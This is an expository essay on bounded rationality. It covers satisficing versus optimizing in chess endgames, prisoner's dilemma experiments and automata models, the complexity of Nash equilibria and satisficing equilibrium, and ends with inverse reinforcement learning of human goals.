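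Hey and colleagues gave 48 subjects 100 problems of this kind. The subjects set their aspiration levels close to halfway, but their choice among the three methods agreed with the rule only 56 percent of the time. They chose not to deliberate in half the problems, whereas the rule recommended not deliberating in 17.5 percent. They also earned more than they would have by following the rule, 31.8 units a problem rather than 24.3, probably because the rule guards against the worst case and they did not. Manski's rule only partly solves the regress, because it assumes that the person knows both costs and can work out the rule without effort.

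### The charge against behavioural economics

Behavioural economists set out to make economic models psychologically realistic, but Berg and Gigerenzer argue that most of them have kept Friedman's method rather than siding with Simon, and have made the optimization harder. Their main example is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 to explain why people's choices between gambles violate expected utility. To follow it literally, a person would transform every probability and payoff, multiply them in pairs, add up the products for each gamble and choose the highest total. That is more work than expected utility requires, and few would defend it as an account of what people do.

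Berg and Gigerenzer add that much of these models' apparent success comes from their adjustable numbers. In one set of 100 choices between gambles, a later version of prospect theory with five adjustable numbers matched 99 percent of the majority's choices when researchers picked the numbers to fit those same choices. With numbers taken from an earlier study, it matched 75 percent. A rule that Gigerenzer helped invent, which has no adjustable numbers, matched 85 percent. It compares gambles on one feature at a time and stops at the first large enough difference. Fixing the numbers beforehand is the right test, but one set of gambles can't establish which model is better in general.

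They also answer Friedman's billiard player with the example of a baseball player, who catches a high ball as if he had calculated where it would land. In fact, once the ball is high enough, he runs so that the angle of his gaze stays nearly constant, which brings him to the right place. Both accounts predict that he catches the ball, but they differ on how. A player who had calculated the landing point would run straight there and wait, and could point to it beforehand. Real players often run back and then forward again, and even experts find it very hard to point to the spot. A coach who believed the calculating model would give players data on wind and spin, but they need good eyesight and speed instead.

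Berg and Gigerenzer argue that simple rules can give better results as well as save effort. If a simple rule only saved effort, economists could treat it as optimization that takes the effort of deciding into account. One of Berg and Gigerenzer's examples is the equal-split rule for investing, which divides money equally among all available assets. They report that DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) found that equal-split portfolios had higher returns and lower risk than portfolios chosen by a standard optimizing model.

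The result is possible because the optimizing investor has to estimate the figures he uses. For 25 assets, these are 25 average returns, 25 measures of risk and 300 correlations between pairs of assets. He will put the most money into the assets that look best in past data, and some of those were just lucky. Equal splitting avoids this mistake because it uses no estimates. An investor who knew the true figures could always do at least as well by calculating, so the simple rule's advantage depends on a shortage of reliable data.

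## Chess endgames with known answers

A chess player can see every legal move without searching but usually can't tell how good any of them is, whereas the book seller knows what each offer is worth. Researchers can therefore use chess to study limited computation separately from limited knowledge. Endgames with few pieces left are especially useful because computers have solved them but people still find them hard. Two economists have used these positions to study whether experienced players compare moves and choose the best, or play the first one that looks good enough.

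### Solved positions

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a theorem which implies that every chess position has a definite value. Either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Every legal move is therefore a winning, drawing or losing move, and an optimizer who has a winning move will always play one. Finding a winning move is difficult because there are so many lines of play to check. Simon estimated that there are 10²⁴ for eight moves by each side, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 30 million years to get through them.

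A computer can solve positions with few pieces by working backward, as the house seller did from his last day. It starts with every possible checkmate. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The computer applies these rules until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Programmers have stored the results for positions with up to six pieces in files called tablebases. Tablebases for seven pieces also exist but take up more than 100 terabytes.

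*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) explained why tablebases are a better standard than chess engines, the programs that play full games. Engines easily beat the best human players, but they only estimate how good a move is. An engine may rate one move above another when both lead to a draw, and a player who chooses the lower-rated move has not made a mistake. With a tablebase, a blunder is any move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

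"Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection" examined 24.6 million positions from three-minute online games and 880,000 from top tournaments. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. Even a simple measure of difficulty, based on how many of the legal moves were blunders, helped predict them. A model that gives each player a fixed error rate would therefore leave out the strongest of these predictors.

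### Satisficers and maximizers who misjudge moves

Salant and Spenkuch (2026), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, compared two kinds of player, both of whom have to estimate a move's true value. Their estimates vary more for complex moves than for simple ones, but the average estimate depends only on the true value.

The satisficer examines moves in a random order and plays the first whose estimate exceeds his aspiration level. If none does, he plays the last move he examined. The maximizer considers at least two moves, and perhaps all of them, and plays the one with the highest estimate. Even the maximizer has one realistic limit, because he may overlook some moves.

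Suppose a player has three moves, all winning. His estimates of each follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and his aspiration level is 0. Either kind of player then chooses each move a third of the time. Now suppose that one move becomes more complex, and the standard deviation of its estimates rises to 2. If the maximizer considers all three moves, the chances become:

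| | Complex move | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | 23.6% | 38.2% |
| Maximizer | 44.5% | 27.7% |

A simple move's average estimate is two standard deviations above the satisficer's aspiration level, so it passes his test 97.7 percent of the time. The complex move's average estimate is only half a standard deviation above that level, so it passes 69.1 percent of the time. He therefore plays the complex move 69.1 percent of the time when he examines it first, 1.6 percent when he examines it second and almost never when he examines it last. On average, he plays it 23.6 percent of the time, and the other two moves share the rest.

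The maximizer overrates the complex move as often as he underrates it. When he badly overrates it, he plays it. When he badly underrates it, he plays another move, but he would have done that two times out of three anyway. His errors therefore make him choose the complex move more often. (With only two equally good moves the errors would cancel out, and he would still choose each half the time.)

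Salant and Spenkuch proved that the direction of these effects does not depend on the numbers in the example. If one winning move becomes more complex, a satisficer becomes more likely to play each of the other winning moves, while a maximizer becomes less likely to play them or stays equally likely. The satisficer's aspiration level only has to lie between the average estimates of a losing move and a winning move. Researchers don't need to know its exact value, so they can't adjust it afterwards to fit the choices. They also don't need to know the order in which the satisficer examines moves, provided that complexity does not affect that order.

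### What the players did

The data came from Lichess, a free website where most games are fast. Salant and Spenkuch took every rated game from January 2013 to August 2020 and kept positions with six or fewer pieces in which the player had at least one winning move and at least one that did not win. To exclude inexperienced players, they dropped each person's first thousand endgame moves from winning positions. This left about 227 million choices by some 237,000 players.

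Players failed to choose a winning move about 6 percent of the time, roughly a quarter of the rate that random choice would have produced. They went on to win 31 percent of games after such a mistake, compared with 74 percent after a winning move.

Predictions that assume optimal play would therefore be right 94 percent of the time about whether a player keeps a winning position, but the assumption is much less useful for predicting which move the player chooses. The average position had 20.6 legal moves, of which 15.5 were winning, and an optimizer who cares only about the result has no reason to prefer one winning move to another.

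Salant and Spenkuch measured the complexity of a move in two ways. Depth is the number of moves to checkmate if the winning side mates in as few moves as possible and the losing side holds out as long as possible. Width is the number of replies the opponent has. Both are rough measures of how many continuations a player would have to examine.

In an experiment to check the measures, 3,966 online chess players each saw 25 endgame positions with one move highlighted and had between 5 and 45 seconds to decide whether the move was winning, drawing or losing. Correct answers earned tickets in a raffle for gift certificates. Players misjudged 37 percent of the moves, and they misjudged complex ones more often. An increase of one standard deviation in depth (about 14 moves) raised the error rate by 9 percentage points, compared with only 2 points for an increase of one standard deviation in width.

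In the Lichess games, players tended to avoid complex winning moves. Salant and Spenkuch compared choices in which the other available moves were alike in type and depth, and adjusted for differences between players. When a winning move was one standard deviation deeper, or about 18 moves further from checkmate, players were 13.9 percentage points less likely to choose it. They were slightly more likely to choose a losing move if it was complex. Satisficing predicts both results, because larger errors in evaluating complex moves push more good moves below the aspiration level and more bad moves above it.

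The two models make opposite predictions about the other winning moves. In positions with more than one winning move, players were 1.5 percentage points more likely to choose a different winning move for each extra move of depth in one winning move, and 0.5 points more likely for each extra reply open to the opponent. A maximizer of the kind modelled should have become less likely to do so.

Because a minority of players could produce a large average effect, Salant and Spenkuch repeated the test separately for each of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand choices. For more than 97 percent of these players, the effect had the sign that satisficing predicts, regardless of the measure of complexity. Salant and Spenkuch could reject maximization at the 5 percent significance level for more than 80 percent of the players. These results provide much stronger evidence about individuals than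 the tests on penalty takers provide, because each penalty taker had only a few dozen kicks.

An earlier version of the study, NBER's *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess* (2022), reported that players made fewer mistakes when they had more winning moves and more mistakes when they had more drawing or losing ones. When the proportions stayed the same, there was no sign that having more moves to choose from led to more mistakes. In the laboratory, by contrast, people missed the best sum more often when the list was longer. Satisficing can explain both results. A satisficer may stop before reaching the one best sum in a list, but a chess position often has many winning moves, and finding any of them is enough.

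### What the test rejects

The median player had 22 seconds left on the clock and spent one second on the move, and the average time per move was 1.7 seconds. That is too little time to compare 20 moves, so the players may well have satisficed only because they were in a hurry.

Salant and Spenkuch therefore repeated the test on slow games, in which each player could expect to have at least 25 minutes. The effects were slightly larger than in the full sample, at 1.8 percentage points for each move of depth and 0.7 for each extra reply. They also tested a much smaller set of games from international tournaments, where 16 of 20 estimates were statistically significant and had the same sign as on Lichess. The other four were too uncertain to have a clear sign. The result therefore extends beyond speed chess, although players in a slow game may still be short of time by the endgame.

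In the earlier version of the study, more time reduced the harm that complexity did to players' choices, and better players benefited more. But AlphaGalileo's *Complex decisions* describes research on professional tournaments in which faster moves tended to be better, even after the researchers allowed for time pressure and the complexity of the decision. A satisficer plays a good move as soon as he sees one and thinks for longer when nothing he examines looks good enough, so this finding doesn't mean that players would improve by hurrying.

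A more serious difficulty is that winning moves are equally valuable only to someone who will play perfectly afterwards. Players who had just chosen a winning move failed to win 26 percent of the time. A player who knows he may make a mistake later, or run out of time, has good reason to prefer a checkmate in three moves to one in forty. He would avoid winning moves that take long to produce a win even if he compared every move and chose the best.

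Salant and Spenkuch answered a version of this objection, that players might like to win quickly. They looked at positions where every winning move was at least 50 moves from checkmate, since players can hardly tell a win in 55 moves from a win in 70, and the result still held. They also compared winning moves of equal depth but different width, meaning the number of replies open to the opponent. Wider moves led to quicker wins on average, because they gave the opponent more chances to choose a reply that lost faster. Players who wanted a quick win should have preferred wider moves, but players avoided them.

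That is a good answer, but it relies on width as a measure of complexity, which the experiment supports less well than depth. Among participants who used Lichess, width had no statistically significant effect on errors once the analysis controlled for depth. Width may still matter, because the sample was small compared with the one from real games.

The model also assumes that complexity makes estimates more variable without lowering the average estimate of a winning move. A careful maximizer might discount an estimate he knows is unreliable. Suppose that before looking at the three moves in the example, he expects their values to average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The statistically correct weight on his impression is then 0.8 for a simple move and 0.2 for the complex one, so his estimates average 0.8 for each simple move and 0.2 for the complex one. He would play the complex move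 about 5 percent of the time and each of the others about 47 percent. This maximizer would respond to complexity in the same direction as the satisficer. The model also assumes that complexity doesn't affect which moves he considers. A maximizer who tended not to notice complex moves would also respond in that direction.

Even if none of this is happening, the players may still be optimizing under costs. Like the book seller, a player should look further only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Once he is sure a move wins, the expected gain is zero, because no other move can be worth more. He should play it at once, however little his time is worth. If he isn't sure, a second look has some value, but it also uses time he may need later.

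The test therefore rejects only a narrow version of maximization, in which a player estimates at least two moves, takes his estimates at face value, treats every win as equally good and plays the move with the highest estimate. The result is still useful because economists often model errors by adding random noise to the value of each alternative and assuming that people choose the alternative with the highest resulting value. In these endgames, that model gets the direction of an effect wrong for most players. But the test can't show whether the players' aspiration levels are habits or the best levels for someone with limited time.

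### Predicting the next move

Salant and Spenkuch predicted how choices would change, not which move a player would make. To predict the move, one might start with a chess engine, since good players try to play good moves. If people fall short only because they can't look far enough ahead, limiting how far the engine looks ahead should make it better at predicting their moves. Chess websites weaken engines in this way to give ordinary players a fair game.

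McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this idea on Lichess games between players at nine levels of skill. They used 15 versions of the chess engine Stockfish, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could look, and these predicted between 33 and 41 percent of human moves. The version that looked furthest ahead predicted best, even though it played far better than the people it was predicting. Every version was also more accurate for strong players than for weak ones. A weakened engine may lose as often as a weak player but make different mistakes, so adding a limit to an optimizing model will not make it realistic if people have a different limit.

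Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, did somewhat better, reaching at most 46 percent. McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained a similar program, Maia, on human games to predict the move a person would make rather than find the best one. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar skill. The best result was 52.9 percent, and each version was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on.

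Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in positions with one clearly best move as in positions with several good ones. Its advantage therefore isn't explained by the fact that each program had to name a single move, which meant an engine could be marked wrong for choosing one good move when the player had chosen another. Maia was also better at predicting blunders, including large ones. Someone who assumed optimal play would have to conclude that a player who blundered was trying to lose. Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when the researchers let it search through possible continuations, which is how Leela gets much of its strength.

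*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, the latest successor to the original Maia, predicted 57.1 percent of moves in a test on 884,049 positions from Lichess, compared with 51.6 percent for the original and 55.9 percent for Allie, a rival program. Allie did slightly better with a search than without one, so searching ahead no longer has to make predictions worse. Monroe and colleagues also used Maia-3's design to improve Leela, training that version on games the engine had played against itself. Essentially the same kind of network can therefore learn to play like a person or like a champion engine, depending on the moves it learns from.

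Maia is not a satisficing model, because it has no explicit aspiration level and its designers did not program it to examine moves one after another. Its success is evidence that one can predict people's moves better by learning from their choices than by assuming that they choose well, but it doesn't establish how they choose.

The test of Maia-3 also excluded the rest of each game once either player had less than 30 seconds left. More than half of the endgame choices that Salant and Spenkuch studied came from players with less time than that. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept such positions and trained two nearly identical programs on them, one of which was also given the clock times and how quickly the players had been moving. The program with this timing information correctly predicted 56.2 percent of nearly 1.5 million moves,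 compared with 55.5 percent for the other. The gap grew to 2.4 percentage points when the player had less than 5 percent of his starting time left.

The programs differed more clearly in how often they blundered. People blundered in 11.6 percent of the positions where they were nearly out of time, compared with 11.4 percent for the program with the clocks and 9.5 percent for the one without them. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the first program the same positions with false clock times that showed plenty of time left, and its blunder rate fell to 9.0 percent. It had learned to play worse when a person would have had less time to think. A modeller can see how much time a player has left before he moves, and so doesn't have to infer this limit from the choices it is meant to explain.

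## The prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

A chess player who runs short of time plays worse, but in some games a limit on computation leaves both players better off, because neither can carry out the plan that would have ended their cooperation. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma in which both players know the number of rounds.

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns nothing. A player always earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two optimizers who play once will both defect and earn 1 each, even though both would earn 3 if they cooperated.

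Now suppose they play 100 rounds. The threat of punishment in the next round could give both a reason to cooperate, but no round follows round 100, so both defect in it. Because they will do so whatever happens in round 99, defecting in round 99 can't make later rounds worse for either player, and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and so on back to the first, much as Simon's house seller reasoned back from his last day. In every Nash equilibrium, the players defect in all 100 rounds and earn 100 each, whereas full cooperation would have earned them 300 each.

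### Machines that cannot count to 100

A player who follows the plan "tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever his opponent did in the round before. Two such players cooperate throughout and earn 300 each. An opponent who knows that he faces tit-for-tat can do only slightly better. Each defection earns him 1 extra in its own round and costs him 3 in the next, when the other player defects in return. Only a defection in round 100 escapes this cost, so his total is

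300 − 2 × (number of defections in rounds 1 to 99) + (1 if he defects in round 100)

Defecting only in the last round earns 301, defecting from round 99 on earns 299, and defecting throughout earns 103.

A player must know when it has reached round 100 to earn the 301. Game theorists often model limited players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the opponent's latest move. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

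Against tit-for-tat, a machine that defects only in round 100 needs 100 states. Tit-for-tat cooperates in every round, so the machine receives the same input each time. If it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same loop of states and never defect. It must therefore pass through 99 different cooperating states before it reaches one that defects. A machine with fewer states must either defect earlier, which earns at most 299, or never defect, which earns 300.

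If each player has between 2 and 99 states, tit-for-tat is a best response to tit-for-tat, and cooperation in all 100 rounds is a Nash equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the same condition for these payoffs. The limit on states doesn't guarantee cooperation, because constant defection is still an equilibrium.

The idea comes from Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Neyman's players still maximize strictly, but only among plans that a machine of limited size can carry out. His theorem, as he restates it in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, also covers machines large enough to count the rounds. For any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds, if both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives the players an average payoff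 within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With k = 10, that equilibrium gives them an average of at least 2.9 a round in this example, even if each machine has as many as T¹⁰ states.

These larger machines fail to exploit the last round because in equilibrium they must also keep track of a series of random moves by the players. Ten random moves by one player can form 1,024 sequences. A machine that had to remember which one occurred while counting another 90 rounds would need about 92,000 states.

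Cooperation disappears again if the machines are large enough. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that constant defection is the only equilibrium when both machines have at least 2^(n−1) states in a game of n rounds. For 100 rounds that is about 6 × 10²⁹ states, which is also the number of ways an opponent could have played the first 99 rounds.

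This is an unconvincing account of human cooperation. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such models usually produce cooperation through a pattern of play so complicated that following it uses up the machine's capacity. People do not seem to play such patterns. The simple version with tit-for-tat avoids that objection, but it assumes that players cannot count to 100, which people can do, with a pencil if necessary.

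### Limiting states or charging for them

In *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986), Ariel Rubinstein gave each state a cost instead of limiting the number of states. Neyman's limit lets a player use every allowed state without penalty, whereas a player in Rubinstein's model adds a state only if its benefit exceeds its cost. Rubinstein's model is a form of optimization under costs.

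Limiting the number of states and charging for each one can lead to opposite results. Suppose each state lowers a player's payoff by 0.02 in the 100-round game. Counting to 100 then loses more than the 1 it gains, so the charge deters counting just as a limit would. But two tit-for-tat machines never use their defecting state when they play each other. Either player could save 0.02 by switching to a one-state machine that always cooperates, and his opponent could then earn almost 400 by always defecting. The charge therefore removes the threat that sustained cooperation. Rubinstein studied the infinitely repeated game with players who care about the size of their machine only when payoffs are equal. He found that even this slight preference rules out steady cooperation if each machine has to remain the best choice at every stage of the game.

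Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, let players choose any computer program and pay for its running time, memory or size. In their version of the repeated game, each program receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory at all. A program that keeps track of the round number does need memory, and pays a penalty α for it. Mutual cooperation pays 3 and a lone defector gets 5, so a defection in the last round gains 2. Players also discount the future, so a payoff in round m counts for only δ^m of its face value. Two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium if

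α ≥ 2δ^N

where N, the number of rounds, is more than 2 and δ is between 0.5 and 1. If δ is 0.9, memory has to cost at least 0.70 in a ten-round game but only 0.00005 in a hundred-round game. Discounting does much of the work here. Without it, the last defection would always be worth 2, and memory would have to cost at least that much.

If only one player pays for memory, he plays tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

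Penalizing players for computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors without penalties, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose a program that randomizes is penalized more than one that always plays the same move. Every move does equally well against a random opponent, so a player should avoid the extra penalty by always playing rock. His opponent should then always play paper, so he should switch to scissors, and the switching never ends.

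Halpern and Pass concede that a modeller can make almost any strategy an equilibrium by assuming a large enough penalty for switching to another. They reply that people do keep to plans they know are not the best because changing is a nuisance. That may be true, but someone has to measure the penalty beforehand, as with an aspiration level. Halpern and Pass also don't reduce players' payoffs for working out which program is best, so the regress that troubled the book seller remains.

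### How people play

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with students at New York University. The students played 20 or 30 matches, each with a randomly chosen partner, and knew that every match would last four rounds (or eight, in other sessions). Both players got 51 points if they cooperated and 39 if they defected. In the "easy" version, a lone defector got 63 and his partner 22. In the "difficult" version, they got 87 and 5. These are the percentages of students who cooperated:

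| Version | First round, matches 1–15 | First round, matches 16–30 | Last round, matches 1–15 | Last round, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

Backward induction predicts zero cooperation in every cell. This is nearly right for the last round but badly wrong for the first, especially in the easy eight-round game. Modelling the players as machines that cannot count also fails, because such machines would have cooperated to the end. The students knew when the last round had come, and few cooperated in it.

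As students gained experience, cooperation broke down earlier in the match, but this change was slow. In the eight-round games, cooperation lasted about six rounds in early matches and four or five in later ones. Embrey and colleagues found that students gradually settled on "threshold" plans, in which they cooperated until a chosen round, or until the other player defected, and defected from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 57 percent in the first match to 89 percent in the last. The best response to someone who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so thresholds tend to move earlier. Among pairs who got past round 1 without a defection, the most common round for a first defection moved one round earlier for every ten matches.

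Earlier experiments had seemed to give conflicting results on whether people learn to cooperate or to defect. The results varied because beginners often switch back and forth between the two. As they learn to keep to a threshold plan, they cooperate more in the early rounds and less in the late ones, so average cooperation can rise or fall.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and used the models to simulate many more matches. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent after long experience, though by the thousandth match cooperation had fallen to 20 percent in round 4 and 1 percent in round 8. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. The payoffs mattered more than who was playing. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round game played for the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below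 10 percent in fewer than 50 matches.

Nachbar similarly reports in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* that when more successful strategies spread through simulated evolution, cooperation eventually dies out but can flourish for long periods first. Both sets of simulations suggest that the optimizing prediction may be right in the very long run but of little use for the matches people actually play.

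### Why people cooperate

Many researchers assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of the game that differed in length but made cooperation equally attractive.

Suppose a player in the easy four-round game considers only two plans. He can always defect, or he can cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for the rest of the match. Against someone following the cooperative plan, cooperating earns 204 points and defecting 180. Against someone who always defects, cooperating earns 139 and defecting 156. If p is the chance that the other player has the cooperative plan, the two are equally good when

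24p = 17(1 − p)

so cooperating pays if p is above 17/41, or 41 percent. In the difficult eight-round game the equation is 48p = 34(1 − p), which also gives 41 percent. The figure is 19 percent for the easy eight-round game and 100 percent for the difficult four-round game, in line with how much students cooperated in each.

If the number of steps mattered in itself, students should have cooperated more in the difficult eight-round game than in the easy four-round one. In the first 15 matches, first-round cooperation rates were nearly identical. In the later matches, the rate was 12 percentage points higher in the longer game, as the limited-reasoning explanation predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three sessions of each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it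 more valuable.

In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps and three colleagues showed that optimizers may cooperate for much of the game if they are unsure of each other's options, motives or behaviour. By the calculation above, a player in the 100-round game should start by cooperating if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 198 chance that his opponent will cooperate conditionally.

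The students' choices partly fit this explanation. In the easy eight-round game, the most profitable plan against the actual opponents was to start defecting in round 7 or 8 in the first match, and in round 5 or 6 in the last. Someone who optimized against those opponents would have cooperated for several rounds, as most students did. The prediction of constant defection fails there because it assumes that all players expect one another to reason back to the first round. But in the difficult eight-round game, always defecting was the best plan from the first match, and many students took a long time to find it. The 1982 theory also does not include learning, although the students' beliefs changed a good deal from match to match. Removing the most cooperative students from the simulations also made only a limited difference.

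Kindness probably explains less. Hardly anyone cooperated in the last round, when cooperating could only help the other player, and even the most cooperative student defected at least 15 times in the last ten matches. Ability may explain some of the mistakes. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of repeated play against robots, cognitive differences predicted how close people came to optimal play, and other personal differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation.

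Roy Radner's 1986 explanation is the closest to Simon's idea of satisficing. His players are content with a payoff close to the best one. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for all 100 rounds earns 300, and defecting only in the last round earns 301. A player who is satisfied with 300 therefore has no reason to keep track of when the game ends. Cooperation should then increase as the gain from being the first to defect becomes a smaller share of the total payoff.

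Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea (2012) found this pattern in *A Continuous Dilemma*. Their subjects played for 60 seconds and could change their move at any time, so a defector gained only until his partner reacted. In most versions of the game, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent. It was less than half that when the minute was divided into eight rounds, and close to zero when subjects played only once. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the rounds got shorter, and with one-second rounds it was close to the continuous level. Sixty one-second rounds can't have been easier to reason through than eight longer ones, so this result alone cannot distinguish Radner's explanation from limited reasoning. Radner's model also allows many different plans, including defecting a few rounds early, so it is little help in predicting when cooperation will break down.

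### When equilibria are hard to find

The equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is easy to find. In other games, finding an equilibrium may be beyond any computer. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and actions has an equilibrium if players can randomize, but his proof gives no quick way to find one. One method, which works for penalty kicks, is to guess which actions each player uses and then solve for the probabilities. If two players have 50 actions each, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try.

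In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with several players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games. Problems in the class PPAD resemble following one-way streets through an enormous city. Each junction has at most one street in and one street out, and you start at a junction with no street in. Your route can't loop back on itself, so it must end somewhere, but it may pass through more junctions than any computer could visit. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would provide a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

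This limits what practice can achieve. If players had a simple way of adjusting their play that quickly led to equilibrium in every game, a computer could find equilibria just as quickly by simulating the players. So if PPAD problems are hard, no such method exists, and an economist can't assume that experienced players will reach equilibrium in every game.

But the theorem concerns the worst cases as games get larger, so learning can still succeed in particular games. When one player's gain is the other's loss, as with penalty kicks, computers can find an equilibrium quickly, and several simple learning rules bring average play close to it. A player can also still optimize against what he sees. If he knows how often his opponents choose each action, he only has to compare his own actions one by one. The difficulty is in finding choices that are all best responses to one another.

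### Satisficing equilibrium

Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, define a less demanding equilibrium, in which each player uses one of her top k responses to what the others do, and k can differ between players. If k is 1 for everyone, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium without randomizing. If k is 2 for a player, she may also use her second-best response.

Their first example is a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The game has no Nash equilibrium unless players randomize, because at least one player always gains by undercutting the other or going back to 20. With k = 2 there are three equilibria, one where both players ask for 20 and two where one asks for 20 and the other for 19. If both ask for 20, each could earn 39 by asking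 for 19, but 20 is the next best choice. In experiments by Ayala Arad and Rubinstein, people tended to ask for high amounts, which fits values of k up to 4.

Only about 63 percent of games with many players have a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes. Pradelski and Tarbush proved that nearly all have a satisficing equilibrium, in which one player uses her second-best response and everyone else a best response, and that the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. They also studied players who revise their choices at random times, each picking one of her top k actions, with k at least 2. In nearly all games with many players and a bounded number of actions, such players eventually settle on a satisficing equilibrium, though the theorem does not guarantee that they do so quickly.

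These results do not guarantee an equilibrium in every small game. Some two-player games with ten actions each have none unless at least one player accepts her sixth-best response. When players have only two actions, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, k = 2 allows every outcome.

Ranking also differs from Simon's aspiration level, because a second-best action may be almost as good as the best or far worse. In the 100-round game it is very good. If a plan is a list of 100 moves against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout ranks second out of 2¹⁰⁰ plans, behind only the plan that defects just in round 100. But the ranking depends on how the modeller counts plans. Many plans defect only in round 100 against tit-for-tat but would respond differently to other opponents. If each of these counts separately, a vast number tie for first place, and cooperating throughout ranks far below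 second.

Pradelski and Tarbush give a fast algorithm for finding the smallest k consistent with a set of observed choices. They have not yet tested the theory quantitatively, because players in existing experiments had too few actions to choose from. In a new experiment, researchers could estimate each player's k in one set of games and use it to predict her choices in another.

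## Inferring a person's goals from behaviour

An experimenter sets the payoffs, so she can calculate how far a player falls short of the best response. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually sees what a person does but does not know what that person wants or how well they can plan. If the observer assumes that the person optimizes, he will mistake errors for preferences. Similarly, an economist who assumed that the Texas electricity companies bid optimally would have got their costs wrong.

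Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which puts a number on each outcome, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for doing this. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a good driver doesn't need to know the driver's real aims as long as the robot drives well, so Friedman's as-if assumption is enough. But a machine meant to help a person get what she wants has to find her actual goals.

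Either way, the observer needs a model of how goals lead to actions. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an action is usually the total reward the person would get by taking it and acting optimally afterwards. When the parameter β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, her choices approach those of an optimizer. When β is 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action as one worth one unit less, so she often makes small mistakes but rarely makes large ones.

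### A reward three steps away

Suppose a person can either take a visible reward of 5 or follow a path whose payoff appears only three steps ahead. The payoff is worth either 10 or nothing to her, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. She takes the 5.

If the observer models her as a full planner with β = 1, the chance that she would do this is

e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹⁰) = 0.7 percent if the path is worth 10 to her

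e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁰) = 99.3 percent if it is worth nothing

The probability that she values the path therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.7/(0.7 + 99.3), or 0.7 percent. But if he models her as planning only two steps ahead, the path looks worthless to her whether or not she would value the payoff. She would take the 5 with a probability of 99.3 percent either way, so her choice gives him no evidence about whether she values it, and the probability stays at 50 percent.

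The difference affects whether a machine should tell her about the path. If she values it, she gains 5 by switching. The expected gain from telling her is about 2.5 if she plans two steps ahead, but only 0.03 if she is a full planner. A machine that assumed full planning would not tell her, even if interrupting her reduced the gain by only 0.1.

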